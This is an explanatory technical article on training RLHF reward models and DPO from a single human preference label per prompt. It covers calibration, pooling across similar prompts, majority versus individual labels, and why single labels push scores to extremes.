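# Calibration and output diversity of reward models trained on one label per prompt

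## What does it mean to train a reward model on one label per prompt?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judges, because training a language model by trial and error requires far more judgments than people could supply. The overall technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the work done on a language model after it has learned to predict text. The other parts are instruction tuning on sample answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Human preferences matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as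 tone, style and helpfulness.

People can disagree about which of two answers is better. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell a flatmate that they are moving out. Answer A is a short message, ready to send. Answer B is advice on having the conversation in person. Both are good answers, and if every user compared them, 60% would choose A and 40% would choose B. This division is called the population split. It is written as *p*, the share of users who prefer the first answer, so here *p* = 0.6. Researchers encountered such cases as soon as they applied reward modeling to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that its comparisons have no "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two outputs are similar.

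Usually one person compares A with B once, and the training data contain only that judgement, called a label. The data don't record the 60/40 split among users.

### From two answers to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard pipeline, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each prompt in a set of 33,000, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels to adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that the reward model scored its answers higher.

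A reward model is normally itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Turning scores into predictions about people takes an assumption, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write *r(x, y)* for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. Then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

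The prediction depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both scores leaves it unchanged. A margin of zero means even odds, a margin of 2.2 means a 90% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a margin of 4.6 means a 99% chance. For the flatmate prompt, the correct margin is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one way to apply the Bradley–Terry formula, long used to rank sports teams, to human preferences. It assumes that each annotator always picks the answer with the higher utility after their own bias is added, so the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn from the population. If the differences in bias follow a standard logistic distribution, the share of people choosing answer A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability,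 and the model's prediction is an estimate of the population split. Sun and colleagues also point out that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the comparison itself. In that case, a prediction of 60% could mean that a single annotator would choose A 60% of the time, and one label per prompt is consistent with either interpretation.

To train the reward model, developers minimise a cross-entropy loss. For each label, with *y_w* the winning answer and *y_l* the losing one, the loss is

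$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the model gave the eventual winner a 60% chance, the loss is 0.51; if it gave 99%, the loss is 0.01; if it gave 1%, the loss is 4.6. Only the identity of the winner enters the formula. A win for A in a population that splits 60:40 and a win for A in one that splits 99:1 leave identical records.

The policy's training then trades score against distance from a starting point:

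$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and the penalty preserves variety in the output. With no penalty at all, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer. With the penalty, the optimum has a closed form:

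$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term in Z(x), and since that term is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels out of the margin. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the labels directly. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its loss is

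$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where π_θ is the policy in training. It is the reward model's loss with log-ratios of probabilities in place of scores. Whatever a single label does to a margin, under DPO it does to the policy itself.

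### Three routes to a single label

In single-label data, each prompt and pair of answers has one label. This can happen in three ways, which differ in what a model could learn from the data.

In the simplest case, one person judges one pair. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces such a dataset, Arena Webdev Preferences, which contains 6,858 comparisons between machine-built websites, each with the vote of the user who wrote the prompt. Filtering removed the ties, so the dataset omits cases where a user found both sites equally good. For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, but most of those comparisons still reflect one person's opinion. The comparisons were also so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset.

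In other projects, several people judge the same pair and the developer keeps only the majority label. MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotations on each, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators each, include the multiple judgements needed for this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines both datasets. Merging judgements makes sense if disagreement is error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summaries of Reddit posts, single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the most common label out of three matched them 77% of the time.

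If disagreement is a real division of taste, though, merging labels distorts the record of how many people prefer each answer. If many prompts like the flatmate one each had a 60:40 split, labels from randomly chosen individuals would favour the more popular answer 60% of the time. Majority votes of three people would favour it 65% of the time, and those of 101 people about 98%. A reward model that fitted the votes perfectly would predict 65% or 98%, overstating the population's 60% preference in both cases.

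The remaining route is to grade a single answer on its own, with a thumbs up or a mark from one to five. Lambert describes thumbs as one of the most common ways to collect feedback from deployed systems. Developers can turn grades into pairs by matching a prompt's highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one, as in the UltraFeedback dataset. If different people graded the two answers, the resulting label reflects the severity of the graders as well as the quality of the answers, because a 4 from a harsh grader is treated the same as a 4 from a generous one.

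Information is also lost after collection. Many labelling interfaces use a five- or eight-point scale to record how strongly a person prefers one answer, but according to Lambert, these ratings are usually reduced to a winner and a loser before training.

The published evidence suggests that single labels are common, though there is no census and commercial developers keep most of their data private. Ouyang and colleagues report that they collected only one label for most comparisons, from a pool of roughly 40 contractors, "for cost reasons". The summarisation project usually collected one label per comparison to maximise throughput, and drew only 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, for calibration. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref but samples one of the four annotations on each pair, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic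 Alignment* (2025) required real vote shares, so it discarded most of one source dataset, in which only a small subset of comparisons had more than one labeller. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect one annotation per example in practice, or at most a few.

Developers collect one label per prompt mostly to save money. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten. At a dollar each, $40,000 buys one judgement on each of 40,000 prompts or four on each of 10,000. The wider coverage is attractive because a reward model has to score answers to prompts that nobody labelled, but it leaves the comparisons extremely sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard of 130 chatbots, which had 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot on average.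 In reward modelling, each answer is typically compared with one other answer, once, so *N* answers get *N*/2 comparisons. With so few, a reward model can't estimate each answer's score separately, as a leaderboard can for each chatbot, and has to apply what it learns from one text to others that resemble it.

Labels from an AI judge cost less than a cent each, so collecting several per prompt is affordable. But asking the same judge the same question ten times measures how much that judge's answers vary, which may not match how users are divided. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias.

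### Calibration, uncertainty and two kinds of diversity

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all the pairs where it gives the first answer a 60% chance of being preferred, that answer is preferred 60% of the time. The observed frequencies can come from majority votes or from individual judgments, so a model trained on majority labels may be well calibrated for majority votes but badly calibrated for individuals.

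Calibration only requires predictions to be right on average. Suppose a reward model gives the first response a 60% chance of being preferred in every pair in a group, but the true probability is 90% for half the pairs and 30% for the other half. The average is 60%, so the model is calibrated on this group even though it is wrong about every pair. Second-order calibration is a stricter standard that also requires the model to report how much the true probabilities vary around its prediction.

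This is where the two kinds of uncertainty come in. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves, which remains however much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's own lack of knowledge about the true label probabilities, and more data can reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that estimate reward uncertainty, gives the standard decomposition. For a label *Y* (1 if the first answer wins, 0 if not), an input *X* and model parameters θ,

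$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X;\theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X;\theta]\big]$$

with the epistemic part first and the aleatoric part second. If the model knows that the flatmate prompt splits 60:40, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, all of it aleatoric. If instead the model gives equal weight to a 90:10 split and a 30:70 split, its prediction is still 60% and the total is still 0.24, but now 0.09 is epistemic and 0.15 aleatoric. One predicted probability cannot separate a population known to be divided from a population about which the model is unsure.

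Some researchers therefore build distributional reward models, which output a distribution of scores for each answer, described for example by a mean and a variance. The predicted probability that answer A is preferred to answer B is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this scheme under particular assumptions about the distributions. The variance can be interpreted in different ways. *RewardUQ* treats the variance predicted for each answer as aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread among several separately trained reward models as epistemic uncertainty.

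People use the word "diversity" for both reward models and policies. A reward model preserves diversity if it scores competing good answers about evenly. For A and B, a margin of 0.41 does this and a margin of 5 does not. A policy is diverse if its answers to the same prompt vary. The optimal-policy formula connects the two, but the policy's diversity also depends on β. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and the margin is exactly right, then with β = 1 the trained policy divides its answers 60:40 between them. With β = 0.1 it favours A by about 58 to 1. So a policy trained on a correct reward model can still give nearly the same answer every time, and varied answers don't prove that the reward model has the right split.

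If the flatmate prompt is in the training data with one label, that label favours A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Training on this label alone would keep widening the reward margin in favour of whichever answer the labeller picked. Fisch and colleagues show that the same effect leads to infinite margins in DPO. However, the reward model uses the same parameters to score thousands of other prompts, and on some that closely resemble this one, the labeller will have chosen the other way. The model may learn a margin near 0.41, which corresponds to the 60:40 split, or it may strongly favour one answer.

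## Can a model learn how people divide from one label per prompt?

A model can in principle learn how people divide from one label per prompt, although a single label can't show how they divide over that prompt. The usual training loss is lowest, on average, when the predicted probability of a label equals the share of people who would give it, even if only one randomly drawn person judges each prompt.

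### Why the true split gives the lowest loss

Suppose a share *p* of the population prefers A to B, and the model gives A a probability *q*. The loss is −log *q* if the annotator picks A and −log(1 − *q*) if the annotator picks B. Averaged over who the annotator might be, it is

$$L(q) = -p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q), \qquad L'(q)=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the minimum is at *q* = *p*. For the flatmate prompt, with *p* = 0.6, a prediction of 60% has an expected loss of 0.673. The expected loss rises to 0.693 for a prediction of 50%, 0.984 for 90%, and 1.85 for 99%. It is so high at 99% because four annotators in ten will pick the answer to which the model gave a probability of only 1%.

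The training updates lead to the same result. Each label's push on the margin equals the label (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the predicted probability. At a prediction of 60%, a vote for A pushes the margin up by 0.4 and a vote for B pushes it down by 0.6. Since 60% of the votes are for A, the pushes cancel on average, and the margin settles at 0.41.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) apply both rules to automated judges, which are language models that read two answers and state the probability that one is better. They define the target as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers that answer. They prove that, even with only one yes-or-no label per prompt, a judge with the best possible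 expected score reports this probability for almost every input, apart from some clipping near 0 and 1 under the logarithmic rule.

### Pooling similar prompts

The pushes only cancel over many labels, and the flatmate prompt has one. The others have to come from other prompts. Imagine that the training data contain 1,000 prompts of this kind, about telling a landlord, an employer or a tutor some unwelcome news. Each offers a ready-to-send message against advice on having the conversation in person, each splits the population 60:40, and a different randomly drawn person labels each one. About 600 of the labels will favour the message. If the model treats the 1,000 pairs alike and gives them all the same margin *m*, its average loss is

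$$-0.6\log\sigma(m)-0.4\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

This is the same formula as before, so its minimum is still at *m* = 0.41, and the model has learned the split without seeing any pair twice.

The count varies slightly by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15 labels, so in 95% of such datasets the message wins between 570 and 630 times and the margin is between 0.28 and 0.53. With only ten such prompts, anything from three to nine wins would be unsurprising, and the margin could be anywhere from −0.85 to 2.2.

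Nobody tells the model which prompts belong together. It pools texts that it represents similarly, and if their splits differ, it learns the average.

Li and colleagues tested whether this works with language models. They trained Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each, using the Brier score as the reward. Too few datasets have enough annotators per pair to measure splits reliably, so another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, supplied the labels, answering as a randomly chosen persona each time. On 1,000 held-out pairs with ten of these votes each, the trained judge's mean squared error against the vote share was 0.076, compared with 0.126 for the same model before this training, when asked directly for a probability. The trained judge also had a lower error than one trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each (0.097), though the two differed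 in training method as well as data.

Training on single labels improved the judge's estimates of the splits, but they were still far off. An error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Ten votes give a noisy measure of a split, but that noise can account for at most 0.025 of the error, which leaves a typical miss of over 20 points. Some of the improvement may also have come simply from moving probabilities closer to 50%. Shrinking all the untrained model's probabilities towards 50% by one fitted factor reduced the error to 0.084. On a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, training had a clearer advantage over this correction, with an error of 0.089 against 0.117.

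### What the argument requires

The model learns the split among the people who supply the labels. If those people are 40 contractors, users may divide differently. The split it learns also depends on how the developer assigns prompts to the contractors. If one contractor labels every prompt about awkward news, the 1,000 labels record one person's taste, and that person might choose the message every time.

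The labelled comparisons also have to resemble the ones the model will later score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity called connectivity, which is low when two scoring functions could agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree about the test answers. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Models trained on the two safety-focused datasets, which had low connectivity to the test prompts, ordered 74% and 75% of test pairs correctly. A model trained on SHP, whose connectivity was between four and eighteen times as high, ordered 78% correctly, even though its margins were smaller. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%. These figures measure how well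 the models predict which answer wins. Estimating how people divide is harder, so it must need similar prompts even more.

The model must also be able to express the right margins. No real network can represent the true split for every possible prompt, so the proof that the best prediction equals *p* doesn't strictly apply to it. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a weaker result that does apply. They show that a model is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment to its predictions would lower its loss by much. For example, if the first answer wins in only 60% of the pairs for which a model predicts 90%, changing those predictions to 60% would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues think that well-trained deep networks plausibly meet this condition. The result guarantees only calibration, so the model's predictions for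 individual pairs can still be wrong.

The model must also not memorise its training labels, because a network that recognises the flatmate prompt can lower its training loss by predicting the recorded label with near certainty. Each label must be one person's judgement, because merging several people's judgements into one label changes what the model learns.

### Individual labels against majority labels

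Majority votes overstate a 60:40 split, and a model trained on them learns the overstated figure. The more people vote on each pair, the larger the margin becomes:

| Annotators per pair | Majority label favours A | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 1.70 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.9 |

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out the general theory for a simple case. Each example is a list of numerical features, and *m* people label it independently. The probability that a person gives the label 1 is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights for everyone. The direction of the weight vector determines which label is more likely for each example, and its length determines how confident the predictions are. Cheng and colleagues compare a model fitted to all *m* labels on each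 example with a model fitted to the majority label alone.

With all the labels, both the direction and the length converge to the truth as the number of examples grows. With majority labels, the direction still does, but the length converges to a value proportional to √*m*, so adding annotators makes the model more overconfident. This happens because a vote among *m* people is only in doubt when the split is within about 1/√*m* of even. Outside that band, the majority nearly always falls on the same side. As *m* grows, the band narrows, the labels switch more abruptly, and the fitted curve has to become steeper to follow them. When *m* is 1, the majority label is just that person's label, so in this theory a model trained on one randomly drawn person's label per prompt is calibrated, unlike a model trained on the majority label of 25 people.

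Majority labels also lose information as the band narrows, because only the examples inside it help to locate the boundary between the two labels. These examples make up about 1/√*m* of the data when the features follow a normal distribution. The variance of the estimated direction therefore falls as 1/√*m* with majority labels, but as 1/*m* when all the labels are used.

A developer can't reliably recover a population's true weights from majority labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that populations with different true weights can produce exactly the same distribution of majority labels if the number of annotators and the shape of the probability curve are unknown. Even when both are known, recovering the length of the weight vector gets harder as *m* increases.

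Majority labels can still be a reasonable choice. The results above assume that the logistic curve is correct. If it is wrong, for instance because annotators differ in reliability, the direction estimated by the all-labels model eventually stops improving as annotators are added, while the majority-label model's estimate keeps improving. Majority labels also lose little when annotators are almost evenly split on most examples. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) studies labels that have a true value which annotators sometimes get wrong. In that setting, majority voting greatly reduces the error rate if individual mistakes are rare. A developer who only needs to know which answer is better may reasonably merge labels, although the model will still be overconfident.

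Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on images, where datasets with many labels per item exist. One has 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from online workers. Another, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. They fitted logistic models to features from a pretrained network, using up to 35 annotators for the birds and 45 for CIFAR-10H, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Using all the labels improved calibration and reduced classification errors on the bird photographs and on the 441 CIFAR-10H images where annotators agreed at most 90% of the time. It made little difference on the full CIFAR-10H set, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. In a further test with simulated annotators for 60,000 images, using every label beat majority voting and two more sophisticated ways of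 combining labels.

Language reward models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley–Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels from the same datasets. A vote share of 0.6 from five people gives the same loss as their five votes entered separately, so this compares individual labels with merged ones. The vote-share models had smaller margins. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the PersonalLLM dataset, merging the labels raised the cross-entropy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, from 0.73 to 1.25, while accuracy hardly moved (59.2% and 59.5%). This is a sign of overconfidence, because cross-entropy penalizes mistakes more when the model is more confident in them. With MultiPref, majority labels raised the Brier score on PPE-P from 0.236 to 0.295 but lowered it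 on RewardBench, another benchmark, from 0.209 to 0.194. RewardBench pairs mostly have a clearly better answer, which may be why greater confidence improved the score there.

### When one score per answer can't fit the splits

So far each prompt has had one kind of pair, and for any split there is a margin that fits. Pooling makes fitting harder because the pooled prompts will have different kinds of pair. For example, the flatmate prompt could have a third answer, C, which is a rambling version of the advice in B. The 60% who want a message rank the answers A, B, C. The 40% who want advice rank them B, C, A. A then beats both B and C 60:40, even though everyone prefers B to C.

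Pukdee and colleagues call this set of splits the conditional preference distribution. For each prompt and pair of answers, it is the probability that the first one wins, given that those two were compared:

$$\omega_x(A,B)=\frac{f_x(A,B)}{f_x(A,B)+f_x(B,A)}$$

Here *f_x(A, B)* is how often the data contain prompt *x* with A as the winner and B as the loser. The definition makes no assumption about scores, so it applies even if no reward function could have produced the comparisons.

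A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these splits only if the odds multiply. For example, if the odds are 3:2 for A over B and 3:2 for B over C, they must be 9:4 for A over C. Pukdee and colleagues show that the odds multiply in this way whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. They warn that the odds may not multiply in other cases, such as when someone writes the better answer by editing the worse one.

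When the odds don't multiply, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true splits. This is because the expected loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true splits and the model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the three flatmate pairs are equally common, the closest model gives A a 42% chance against B, A a 78% chance against C, and B an 82% chance against C. The true figures are 60%, 60% and 100%. More data won't remove these errors. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 when a Bradley–Terry model could fit the true splits, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 when it couldn't.

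In the flatmate example the compromise even reverses the order of A and B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain which order comes out. They assume unlimited data, no restriction on the scores, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. At the lowest loss, no change to any answer's score can help, which means that for every answer *a*

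$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

where *p(a, c)* is the share of people who prefer *a* to *c*. The left side is the answer's predicted total of wins against the others, and the right side is its actual total. An answer with a higher actual total must therefore have a higher score. Ranking candidates by this total is a voting rule called the Borda count. A's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and B's is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so the reward model ranks B first although most people prefer A. If the data never included C, the model would have learned the 60:40 split correctly. What a reward model learns about two answers can thus depend on which other answers the developer chose to compare them with.

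The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, with a value of −1, while the other 20% need it and value it at +20. Mentioning the grant does more good than harm, with an average value of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80% of the labels will favour leaving it out, so the reward model will score that answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The labels would be the same if the poorer students valued the information at +2,000.

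The model is well calibrated, since it has learned the 80:20 split exactly. The minority loses because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The order learned from comparisons does match the order of average values if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The grant breaks this condition because opinions vary far more about it than about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that counting strength of preference would give the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

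Labels can also conflict because annotators were given different instructions. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of these prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness labels for 52%, and one trained on both for 25%. The researchers propose distributional reward models, in which such conflicts show up as a wide spread of scores.

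## When does training on single labels produce extreme scores?

Training on single labels produces extreme scores when a reward model can fit each pair separately and trains long enough to do so. The pooling argument depends on 1,000 prompts about awkward news sharing one margin, but a network with billions of parameters can give each prompt its own margin.

### Why a pair with one label has no best margin

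Suppose the flatmate prompt's only label favours A, and let *m* be the margin of A over B. The loss and its slope are

$$\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \ell'(m)=-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

The slope is negative at every finite *m*, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, which never reaches zero.

Disagreement changes this. If five people label the pair and three choose A, then

$$\ell(m)=-3\log\sigma(m)-2\log\sigma(-m),\qquad \ell'(m)=5\sigma(m)-3$$

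The slope is zero where σ(*m*) = 0.6, which gives a margin of ln(1.5), or about 0.405. A pair with five unanimous labels would have no finite best margin either. With a 60:40 split, about 9% of pairs labeled five times would get unanimous labels.

No training run reaches an infinite margin, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. If training adjusted this margin directly, in small steps starting from zero, the margin *m* would satisfy *m* + *e^m* = 1 + *t*, where *t* is the sum of the step sizes. That gives margins of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9 for *t* = 10, 100 and 1,000, which correspond to predictions of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. How extreme the scores become therefore depends on when training stops.

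On the 1,000 similar prompts, a model that memorises the labels ends up with about 600 large positive margins and 400 large negative ones. Its training loss is close to zero, while giving every prompt the correct shared margin of 0.41 results in a training loss of about 0.67. On new prompts, the memorising model has the higher loss. If it copies the label of the most similar training prompt and predicts it with 99% confidence, it would agree with a new annotator only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and its average loss would be about 2.2, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%.

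### What one unlucky comparison can do

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single comparison can mislead a policy. The paper studies a bandit, a simplified problem with no prompts and a fixed list of options called arms. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1 and arms 2 and 3 have 0, so under the Bradley–Terry model arm 1 beats each of the others 73% of the time. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of arm 1 with arm 2, but only one of arm 1 with arm 3.

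The 1,000 comparisons determine the margin between arms 1 and 2 quite precisely. Arm 3's score depends on one comparison, which arm 3 has a 27% chance of winning. If arm 3 wins, its best-fitting reward is infinite, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring arm will always pick it and earn nothing. If arm 1 wins, the fitted margin is infinite in the other direction, which is just as overconfident but doesn't mislead this policy.

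The theorem generalises the example. For any number of comparisons *n* above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-armed problem in which full training fails with a probability of at least 9%. When it fails, the expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount, and the policy earns none of the possible reward of 1. Arm 3's expected share of the comparisons is 1/*n*. It appears exactly once with a probability of at least 0.36 and then wins with a probability of over 0.26, which multiply to give the 9%. More data would fix the problem if arm 3's share stayed constant, but here the share shrinks as the dataset grows. With more arms, the probability of failure can approach 1. Reward-model data resemble that case, because nearly every answer appears in only one comparison, as arm 3 does when training fails.

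The same analysis suggests why brief training works. If all arms start with equal scores, a single gradient step on the whole dataset moves each score in proportion to the arm's wins minus its losses. Arm 1 would win about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2 and lose 269, so its score would rise far more than that of arm 3, which has at most one net win. Stopping early limits how far the scores of rarely compared arms move. The drawback is that the scores also depend on how often the developer compared each arm.

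### Softening the labels

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each label starts at 1 for the recorded winner. After each epoch, or pass through the data, the algorithm mixes the label with the model's current prediction for that pair:

$$y_{\text{new}}=(1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{old}}+\lambda\,\sigma(m)$$

The next epoch trains on the new labels. In the language-model experiments, λ was 0.7. Suppose that after one epoch the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance. The label falls from 1 to 0.72, and the pair now has a finite best margin of 0.94. If similar pairs mostly went the other way, the model might give the recorded winner only a 30% chance. The label would then fall to 0.51, and training on the pair would move its margin towards zero.

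In the bandit, this works because the two updates run at different speeds. When a pair is compared often, the model learns the margin before the labels move much, but when it is compared rarely, the labels drift towards one half first and the margin stays small.

Zhu and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons using the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. With ordinary training, reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs. With smoothing, the test loss kept falling until training converged. They then trained a small policy against each reward model. The true reward soon began to fall for policies trained against the ordinary reward models but kept rising for those trained against the smoothed ones. For both methods they had picked the reward model with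 the lowest validation loss, so early stopping alone didn't prevent the decline.

Smoothing still depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the algorithm's only fixed points give every arm the same reward. Their guarantee for well-covered pairs assumes that the labels barely change during training. A λ of 0.7 moves each label most of the way to the model's prediction after one epoch, so the guarantee doesn't explain the language-model results. They also tried a variant that has the true rewards as a fixed point, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments and overfitted.

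Label smoothing is a simpler method, which softens every label by the same amount and leaves it there. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses it as a baseline with ε = 0.1. In the usual form, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the loss for a pair with one label is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, so even a model that memorises the label gives it a probability of only 90%. The push on the margin is 0.9 minus the predicted probability, instead of 1 minus that probability. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that this reduction is the same for every pair. Smoothing therefore treats a prompt that divides people the same way as one with an obvious answer. It also shifts what the model learns by pooling slightly toward an even split. A 60:40 split becomes 58:42, and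 a 99:1 split becomes about 89:11.

The reported accuracy gains from label smoothing are small. *GRAM* (2025) tests smoothing on a generative reward model, which expresses its judgement as text. Standard smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on the UniFeed test set and from 82.1% to 82.5% on RewardBench. A version designed for the task reached 70.6% and 83.6%. Because smoothing caps confidence, it should affect calibration more than accuracy, but these figures don't measure calibration.

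### Why DPO can abandon even the preferred answers

Under DPO, the margin is β times a log-ratio of the policy's probabilities, so it can become infinite only if some answer's probability goes to zero. Fisch and colleagues analyse a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. They prove that, for any β, the loss approaches its minimum only as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's goes to infinity. They also show that, for every policy at the minimum, each losing answer's probability goes to zero, while each winning answer keeps some probability, however small.

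The penalty weight β doesn't prevent extreme scores. In reinforcement learning, β weighs a finite score against the distance from the reference policy. In DPO, it only multiplies the log-ratio inside the loss. To reach a margin of 4.6, the log-ratio has to be 4.6 if β is 1 and 46 if β is 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference at any given loss and slows its drift. But the loss still falls whenever the log-ratio grows, so the end point is the same.

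The corollary also allows the preferred answers to become very unlikely, because the loss contains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose A is preferred to B and the reference policy gives them equal probability. A policy that produces A almost every time and B with probability 10⁻⁵⁴ has essentially the same loss as one that produces A once in a million attempts and B with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. The second policy puts nearly all its probability on text that no annotator judged.

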